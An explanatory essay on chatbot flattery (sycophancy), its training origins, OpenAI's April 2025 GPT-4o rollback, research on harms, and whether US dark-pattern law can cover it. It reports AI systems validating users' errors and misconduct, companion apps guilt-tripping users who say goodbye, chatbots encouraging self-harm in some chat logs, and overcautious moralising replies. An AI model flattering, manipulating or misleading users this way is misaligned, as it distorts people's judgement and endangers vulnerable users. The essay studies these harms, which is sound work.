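# Can chatbot flattery be regulated as a manipulative design practice?

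## What is chatbot flattery, and how does it get into a product?

Chatbot flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is the tendency of a chatbot to agree with, praise or validate its user more than the facts or a fair adviser would support. It drew wide notice in April 2025, when OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it was too eager to please. Personal advice is now among the most common uses of chatbots. A chatbot that nearly always agrees is a bad adviser, but it may still be popular and so keep its subscribers. Lawyers and regulators have therefore begun to ask whether flattery belongs with the manipulative design practices that consumer law already restricts, such as making customers phone to cancel a subscription they started with one click. The answer depends largely on which behaviour is meant and how it got into the product.

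In ordinary English, "sycophant" implies a motive. Most of the dictionary definitions collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describe someone who praises powerful people in the hope of gaining from it. A language model doesn't stand to gain in this way. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces its flattery to training data, optimisation objectives and design choices, none of which requires the model to intend anything. If anyone hoped to gain from the flattery, it was the company, and whether the company did is a question of fact.

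Flattery also differs from factual error. A chatbot that invents a court case is giving false information, usually called hallucination, while a flattering reply may be perfectly accurate, as Du and colleagues point out. In *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), a test user, a teacher, offered the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", which sounds deep but has almost no content. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied that it had "a poetic, contemplative quality" and that the tension between "jumble" and "balance" was "genuinely interesting". A falsehood is hard to identify in that reply, though a candid friend would be unlikely to write it.

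Politeness affects how a chatbot delivers a judgement, not the judgement itself, so a polite reply could still have asked the teacher what the sentence meant. Warmth is harder to separate from flattery. "I understand why you feel that way" evaluates nothing, so Vennemeyer and colleagues do not count it as praise, but a long run of such remarks without correction starts to look like approval. Experts disagree about cases like this. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts and found that 94.3% thought flattery a significant problem in current systems. The respondents reliably recognised open flattery and unwarranted praise, but not softened feedback or a deferential tone. A legal definition that covered the latter two would go beyond what the field agrees on.

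A chatbot should agree with a user who is right. Researchers at Meta therefore define the problem as inappropriate agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count a reply against a model only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance.

### Agreement, validation and praise

The plainest kind of flattery is agreement with a false claim. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model flatters this user if it answers 5 when it would otherwise have answered 6. Most research concerns behaviour like this, because the right answer is known. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 deal with models openly giving in on checkable claims. How much a model gives in depends heavily on its instructions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed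 and Fain (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini questions that invite common misconceptions, then repeatedly pressed it toward another answer. It ended up accurate 59.6% of the time with no special instructions, 81.9% when told to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7% when told to put agreement first.

A chatbot can also validate what a user has done. There is usually no fact to check in these cases, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 models with human judgement. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong, choosing only posts where the vote went against the writer. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of these cases. Across general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's conduct 47% more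 often than human advisers did. The human answers came from Reddit voters and newspaper columnists, so the comparison probably reflects American social norms. A chatbot can validate users even while disagreeing with them. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers that they did what was right for them, it contradicts the user's stated belief but still flatters them.

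Excessive praise is a separate form of flattery. Vennemeyer and colleagues score the praise in a reply, estimate how much the user's contribution merited, given its quality and the user's likely ability, and count anything above that as excessive. (A five-year-old who gets a sum right merits more praise than an engineer who does the same.) By this measure, 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4 contained excessive praise, against 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, among Chinese models, 29.0% for Qwen3 30B and 32.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rates were far higher on subjects without an answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of replies on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. Part of the problem is that praise varies little with merit. Between the least and the most deserving tenth of contributions to GPT-5.4, the praise merited rose nearly 200-fold on the researchers' scale, while the praise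 given varied only about fourfold.

These kinds of flattery can vary independently. Ye and colleagues describe evidence that researchers can turn agreement and praise up or down separately inside a model. They also note that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic of the models covered by one benchmark, built on factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic on another, built on personal advice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes to reduce sycophancy, but the model still showed plenty of it on the advice benchmark. A company can therefore truthfully report progress on one kind of flattery while leaving its users exposed to another.

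### How preference training works

Much of a chatbot's flattery comes from how companies train the model after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this later training for ChatGPT. The company trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then has it write answers to prompts, scores them, and updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, which are numbers that training pushes the model to increase. Some track correctness or safety, and others track whether users like the answer.

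Preference training is the usual way to turn people's likes into such a number:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives every answer a score, and in the standard version the gap between two scores fixes the predicted odds. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time.
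3. The company adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started with.

Training can make a chatbot flatter its users even if nobody asks for flattery at any step. If raters slightly prefer answers that side with whoever wrote the prompt, the reward model learns that preference and the last step amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for the procedure). In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), where β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

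Suppose a model sides with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one. At β = 1, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of about 2.7, so the model agrees about 40% of the time. At β = 2, it agrees about 65% of the time. If the scores are reversed, the odds of agreement shrink by the same factors. If the model almost never sided with the mistake to begin with, multiplying those small odds adds little to how often it agrees.

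Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took prompts in which the user voices or presses a mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write many answers to each prompt and kept only the one with the top score. As the number of answers grew, flattery rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest. Although correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, the version of the chatbot that had gone through preference training agreed with users' mistakes more often across the whole set in this test than the version that had not.

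Raters might prefer answers that agree with the user because support feels kinder, or because they share the user's misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared misconceptions matter much, this preference should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. They have not tested this, but it would matter for consumer chatbots, where the thumbs-up button collects ratings from the people who wrote the prompts.

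### When approval outweighs quality

User approval is one of several training signals, and its weight matters as much as its content. For example, an accurate answer might score 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer to the same question scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training combines the two scores in a weighted sum, with weights that add up to one.

| Weight on approval | Accurate answer | Flattering answer | Higher total |
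|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | Accurate |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | Flattering |

The numbers are invented, and real reward signals are messier. But the example shows that the preferred answer can change even when users' tastes and every individual score stay the same. The change happens because someone moved a weight past one third, perhaps by adding a new approval signal that reduced the influence of the old ones.

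Users can prefer a chatbot that is less accurate. Naveed and Fain had about 400 people discuss policy questions or revise emails with one of four versions of the same assistant. Participants rated the version that had best resisted pressure in accuracy tests as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, even though it had been instructed to remain respectful. Cheng and colleagues also found that people rated flattering advice more highly and were more willing to return to its source. However, Naveed and Fain's two deliberately flattering versions got no better ratings than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. This suggests that a company would lose approval by removing flattery but would not gain any by adding more.

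### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of flattery reaching a product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI described in two accounts published days apart. The company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

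OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". A fuller account on 2 May said the model had gone well beyond compliments, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". As far as an outsider can judge, this is the same arithmetic as in the table above, but neither account gives the weights, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment.

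OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem because none of them tracked flattery. The automated evaluations looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But this kind of test measures approval, so a model that flatters will tend to pass it. Some expert testers did report that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". What its staff knew before release matters for any question of intent. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

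It also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That is a better target than a click, but a flattering chatbot can also keep users satisfied for a long time.

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT after the April version was gone. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The Decoder still describes the model as known for a people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work across and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were choosing it on a given day, but outside developers could still build on it.

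### Other routes: AI judges, memory and user profiles

Later research complicates the thumbs-up explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used one grading method to test three suspected sources of flattery, starting with human ratings. In three large public datasets, the answer people preferred was only slightly more likely to be the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared in cases where the user was right. When users made unsound moral claims, the result depended on who did the rating. Votes on an open website where people compare chatbots favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while ratings in a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

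This weakens the simple theory that people teach chatbots to flatter because people like flattery. It does not overturn Shapira and colleagues' result, because raters who prefer flattery only slightly on average can still prefer it strongly on some prompts, and training amplifies the preference on those prompts. The Meta team examined the ratings without training a model on them, so they could not measure how much training would amplify a modest preference.

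Companies also use AI models as judges in place of human raters, and grading criteria that sound kind can lead these judges to reward flattery. The Meta researchers asked a model to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on criteria that stressed each of 20 such values, and again on criteria that stressed its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria stressed the value and 36.9% when they stressed its opposite. That gap is modest, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce one. When they chose values at random, stressing a value sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

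The largest effect came after training, from what the chatbot knew about its user. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Other studies of memory mostly agree. *OP-Bench* (2026) found more deferential and agreeing language once memory was on, and *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked stored user profiles to more agreement, with Llama 4 Scout as an exception. OpenAI was more guarded in May 2025, saying that memory had made flattery worse in some cases but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. Companies can switch off profiles and memory or keep them away from certain questions, which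 makes these features easier to regulate than a tendency learned from millions of ratings.

Models now differ widely. Without any profile, the 14 in the Meta study agreed inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time on the same questions. The questions were synthetic and an AI grader marked the answers, so these are not rates of flattery in daily use. Still, a company whose model sits near the top of that range will struggle to argue that nobody knows how to do better. Reducing flattery has a drawback, however. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which discourage, dismiss or moralise, had become slightly more common.

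### By-product, tolerated or sought

The same flattering sentence can have quite different histories, and the law may care which one it has.

Flattery may be an unnoticed by-product of training. A company combines its reward signals in good faith, tests for other things, and ships a flattering model without knowing it. OpenAI's account of how it trained the April 2025 update fits this description fairly well. Its account of the launch fits less well, because some testers had thought something was off.

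A company may also notice the flattery and keep it, because users like it or because fixing it would have drawbacks. The closest public example is from August 2025, when OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying customers who preferred its manner, after having written at length about the model's flattery problem. The example is imperfect because OpenAI had already replaced the version at fault, and the warmth those customers asked for is not the same as flattery.

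Finally, a company may make its chatbot flattering on purpose. It would compare a more flattering version with a plainer one, see that the flattering one kept more subscribers, and ship it for that reason. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes this. OpenAI does disclose that its A/B tests track usage patterns as well as thumbs-up clicks, so heavier use could have counted in favour of a launch even if nobody was aiming for flattery. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb a behaviour that drives engagement, but that isn't evidence that a particular firm chose flattery for this reason.

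Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of open questions by three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies, asks whether a company has run A/B tests comparing how flattering and non-flattering behaviour affect growth, retention or conversion to paid accounts. It also asks what the company knew about the risk before release, and how far the responsible executives' pay depends on measures such as daily messages per user. The evidence needed to answer these questions is in test results, launch approvals and pay agreements, which outsiders cannot reconstruct from a chatbot's replies.

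## What harm does flattery do, and how strong is the evidence?

A company's reasons for releasing a flattering chatbot are only part of a legal case. A regulator usually also has to show how the flattery affected people, or was likely to affect them. The strength of the evidence depends on the harm. Psychologists can test whether flattering advice makes people less willing to apologise, because the stakes are low and any effect appears within minutes. It would be unethical to try to make people delusional or suicidal, so the evidence on the gravest harms comes from case reports and chat logs, where the effects of flattery are hard to separate from those of everything else the chatbot did.

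| Harm | Main evidence | Flattery isolated? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted judgement of one's own conduct | Randomised experiments, one exchange each | Yes, but against a disapproving chatbot | Good for attitudes and intentions |
| Worse decisions in general | Randomised experiments | Yes | Mixed |
| Dependence | Randomised trials of three to four weeks; correlations | In one trial | Modest, with small effects |
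| Financial loss | Investment exercises in one experiment | Yes, but nobody measured losses | Very weak |
| Delusion | Case reports, chat logs, a theoretical model | Only in the model | Plausible, cause unproven |
| Self-harm | Case reports, chat logs | No | Weak on cause |

### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues published their study in *Science* in March 2026. They tested the 11 models on Reddit quarrels, ordinary requests for advice, and 6,560 statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models endorsed that conduct 47% of the time on average.

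The article's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, is easy to misread. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. The charts label each model with its difference from the human rate, which suggests that the 48% is in percentage points. The models would then have endorsed users about 87% of the time, compared with about 58% if it were a relative increase.

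The three experiments on users involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute from Reddit in which voters had blamed the writer. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the voters. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their past for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

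After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people felt 43% and 62% more in the right and were 21% and 28% less willing to take those steps. When people wrote to the other party, about 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

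Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a human-like manner caused the effect. They wrote the same advice in a warm, personal style and in a flat, mechanical one, and the style did not change how people judged the quarrel. In another experiment, they told some participants that a person had written the reply. People trusted the AI less than the supposed person but were just as swayed by it, so a notice that the adviser is a machine would probably not remove the effect.

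The main weakness of the *Science* experiments is that the unflattering chatbot disapproved of people's conduct, so they cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, and found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closer to a neutral chatbot by having a model remove the validating language from each reply. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with their flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other party more, or consider that party's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The two teams measured different outcomes, so both results can be true, but some of the effect in *Science* may come from a critical chatbot making people contrite.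 The *Science* experiments also measured intentions immediately after one exchange, so they do not show whether anyone's quarrel lasted longer.

### Opinions, decisions and money

Flattery can also harden political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with a validating chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their views, and conversations with a disagreeable one did the opposite. The chatbot's one-sided choice of facts caused the shift in attitudes, while its validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A rule against compliments could therefore fail to prevent that shift.

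However, standard models had no effect on attitudes in those experiments, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their own experiment is the best evidence against the view that flattering advice makes decisions worse. Each of 1,500 participants completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between investments or deciding how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to flatter more.

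The ordinary chatbot was slanted, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. They also became slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that slanted advice still contains useful information, and that people who expect the slant allow for it.

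Flattering advice can therefore be better than none. But a regulator would more likely ask whether it is worse than the advice the same chatbot could give with less flattery. The experiment suggests it may be, because increasing the flattery weakened the convergence, though it did not leave people further apart than deciding alone did. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a version that flattered less than the ordinary one, which is what a regulator would want companies to ship.

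Their investment and share-price tasks are only loosely relevant to financial harm, because they were exercises rather than decisions about people's savings. The overall result also gives no sign of loss. A chatbot might also cost people money by keeping them subscribed longer than they would otherwise choose, but Cheng and colleagues asked only whether people wanted to use the chatbot again, not whether they would pay for it.

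### Why it matters that users like it

Participants in the *Science* experiments preferred the chatbot that distorted their judgement. They rated flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. This weakens the usual consumer protections, because flattery can fail people while leaving them satisfied. Customers who notice that a product has failed them complain or leave, and complaints are one way regulators learn of problems.

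Many users also don't recognise flattery. Participants often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Rathje and colleagues likewise found that people saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone who mistakes flattery for impartial advice has less reason to seek another opinion.

A company can reply that it is giving customers what they want. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Their preference therefore supports the company's reply better if it sells companionship than if it sells advice. It also means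 that letting users choose a chatbot's personality would not do much to reduce flattery, since many would pick the flattering option.

People do not always prefer more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which fits Naveed and Fain's ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no rise in flattery over time, so competition does not seem to be making chatbots more flattering.

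### What happens over weeks of use

A single conversation cannot show dependence, by which researchers usually mean growing reliance on or attachment to the chatbot. The trial that best isolates flattery is also by Ibrahim and colleagues. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. All three versions used the same underlying model and the same instructions on tone, and none remembered earlier conversations.

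People in the flattering group came closer than the neutral group to treating the chatbot as an equal of friends and family when they wanted advice, with the gap between the two narrowing by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points against 5.70). They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, their emotional wellbeing was no different, and they felt no less understood by the people around them.

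These effects are small, and the researchers had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They had also chosen topics on which the user was considering something unwise, to give flattery a chance to matter. But the effects were no stronger among people with weak social ties, which is evidence against the idea that flattery affects only lonely people. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a small effect on each person adds up across hundreds of millions of users. That is true if the effect lasts, but three weeks is too short to tell whether it does.

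A larger British trial found clearer signs of attachment, but it tested "relationship-seeking" behaviour rather than flattery, meaning that the chatbot joked, simulated emotions and talked about itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They made it more or less relationship-seeking by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. People with the relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one extra person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

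The trial found no measurable effect on emotional or social health, and memory of past chats made little difference to most outcomes. A regulator could use the trial as evidence about human-like manner, but not about agreement or praise. People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Companies commonly use ratings from single conversations in preference training, and these would overstate how much users value this manner in the long run.

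The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effect of the chatbot versions and conversation types assigned to participants. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this correlation could mean either that heavy use makes people lonelier or that lonely people use chatbots more. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of companion-chatbot users, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness, although problematic use was associated with both.

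Some users' accounts of chatbot flattery mention dependence. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what people wrote about ChatGPT's flattery. Many found it only irritating, but about 1.4% of the discussion concerned something like addiction. The 1.4% figure isn't an estimate of how many users become dependent, because people who post about flattery are not typical users.

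### When companion apps resist a goodbye

The clearest evidence that a chatbot's wording can keep people in a conversation concerns appeals to guilt and curiosity. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), tested six popular companion apps, using GPT-4o to play the user in 1,200 short conversations that each ended with a goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by suggesting that it was too soon to go or that the chatbot would suffer. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did this.

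The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages. When it hinted that it had one more thing to say, they sent 3.60. Curiosity explained much of that increase, and enjoyment explained none of it. Anger explained some of the extra messages after more coercive replies. Among people who kept writing in a sample of 250 conversations, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

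People enjoy flattery and want to come back for more, whereas a guilt-laden farewell works against the user's stated wish to leave, which makes it much easier to call manipulative. Companies may also be more likely to lose users over these farewells, since in a further experiment such tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app. Flattery can occur in any reply, but the farewell tactic depends on people saying goodbye, which they did in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of chat records.

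### Comfort and company

Flattery also gives people something they value. Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal problem with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. Those with the flattering one felt more cared for, more recognised for their strengths and more certain about what to do next, but they did not find it more informative. In the three-week trial, people also felt better after flattering conversations. This benefit did not extend to the rest of their lives, although the benefit of feeling understood by another person often does.

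De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness because users felt heard. A chatbot can listen carefully without agreeing. If a company defends flattery with evidence that its chatbot comforts people or improves their decisions, that evidence supports the product as a whole, but it supports the flattery only if a less flattering version would comfort them less. The immediate gains in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence that it would.

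### Delusion

The Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who report emotional harm from chatbots, has documented almost 300 cases in which users came away from long chatbot conversations convinced of outlandish ideas, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). This count shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are or whether the chatbots caused the beliefs.

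*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some believed that they had discovered faster-than-light travel, or that the chatbot was conscious. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

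The researchers report signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, though in one passage of their paper they give the figure as more than 80%. Their category is broad and includes restating what the user has said to show understanding, which a good counsellor also does. Such restatement appeared in 36.3% of messages. An AI model did most of the labelling, and on a sample it agreed with the majority of human labellers 77.9% of the time.

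Other features of these conversations could explain the harm as well as flattery could. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. The study also has no comparison group. GPT-4o produced 81% of the chats whose model the researchers could identify, and if it flattered everyone this much, flattery alone cannot explain why these 19 people became deluded and millions of others did not. Flattery could still be a contributing cause, as alcohol is in car crashes even though most drinkers never have one.

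*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* offers a theoretical mechanism for harm. It models a user who reasons perfectly from probabilities, talking to a chatbot that flatters to varying degrees. Restricting the simulated chatbot to true statements reduces the spiralling but does not eliminate it, perhaps because the chatbot can still choose which truths to mention. Suppose a user gives an idea even odds, and ten true facts bear on it, five that each double the odds and five that each halve them. A user who hears all ten ends up back at even odds. If the chatbot mentions only the five favourable facts and the user mistakes them for a fair sample, the odds rise to 32 to 1, or about 97%, even though the chatbot has said nothing false.

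Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that many people take the slant into account, especially those who use AI every week. But experience evidently doesn't protect everyone, since some of the people in the chat logs had exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

### Self-harm

In 69 messages in the chat logs, users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. It acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2%, which Moore and colleagues do not treat as a fault, since talking about such feelings can help. One user, who had come to believe that the chatbot was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

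These are serious failures, but the percentages are based on a few dozen messages from people who were already in trouble. It is also unclear how many of the failures involved flattery. A chatbot that goes along with a suicidal plan may be deferring to the user, or its safety training may have become less effective during a long conversation, and the two problems would need different remedies. The same uncertainty applies to the deaths alleged in lawsuits. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but these are also case reports.

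They also cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a generative AI chatbot than people on a waiting list did. People in distress can evidently benefit from talking to a chatbot. But the trial compared a chatbot with no treatment, so it is not evidence that flattery caused the improvement.

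## Does flattery fit the definition of a dark pattern?

A dark pattern is a design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. Harry Brignull, a British designer, coined the term in 2010 for websites that trick people into doing things they did not intend. A typical example is a subscription that is hard to cancel. Mathur and colleagues found another example on 140 shopping websites, which put countdown timers on offers that never end. A product can harm people without manipulating them, so evidence that flattery is harmful does not make it a dark pattern.

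A widely used list from 2018 sorts dark patterns into five types: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action (summarised in Dickinson, *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, 2026). Flattery does not fit neatly into any of them. The closest match is confirmshaming, a kind of interface interference in which a website makes people feel bad about refusing, for example with a button labelled "No thanks, I don't want to save money". Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Siren Song of LLMs* that praise can put similar pressure on people without making them feel bad.

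Dickinson warns that the term "dark pattern" is imprecise. Di Geronimo and colleagues reported dark patterns in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps, but they counted any design that seemed to benefit the system instead of the user. Dickinson points out that this is a poor test for free apps, which people get in exchange for seeing adverts or sharing data. A design that merely annoys people is not illegal either. Whether flattery is a dark pattern therefore depends on the definition.

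### The definitions in US law

In 2020 California became the first US state to provide that consent obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *"Dark Patterns" Make Their Appearance in California's New Privacy Law* (2020). The law's definition, which resembles the wording of the failed federal DETOUR Act, covers a user interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Enforcement Advisory No. 2024-02* (2024) adds that dark patterns are "about effect, not intent". Under the state's regulations, reproduced in Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent*, a company's intent is a factor but does not determine whether a design is a dark pattern.

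In a 2022 staff report, *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, described dark patterns as design practices that "trick or manipulate" users into choices they would not otherwise have made and that may cause harm. This description is broader than California's because a design practice need not be an interface, but narrower because the user must have been led to choose differently. It is not a legal rule, so the FTC would still have to show that a practice was unfair or deceptive.

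California's definition has legal force, but it is mainly used to decide whether people have validly agreed to a company's use of their data. It could matter if a chatbot flattered a user into sharing her contacts, but praise for her business plan would involve no consent to invalidate. The same definition now appears in a California law on large social media platforms, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, so legislators can extend it beyond privacy. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act contains a related rule for online platforms.

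According to Koley Jessen's *What are Dark Patterns?*, several other states have privacy laws with a similar definition that also covers any practice the FTC calls a dark pattern. The FTC could therefore bring flattery under those definitions by calling it a dark pattern. Even then, the effect would probably be limited to consent, since that is what the definition governs in those laws.

### How researchers classify flattery

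Researchers who study chatbots already call flattery a dark pattern, but they use the term more broadly than lawyers do. In May 2026, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights organisation, published *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a taxonomy of 37 patterns. Joshi et al. drew on hundreds of existing taxonomies and kept the patterns that could apply to chatbots. They then looked for examples in current products, partly by trying out prompts themselves. They did not measure how often the patterns occur.

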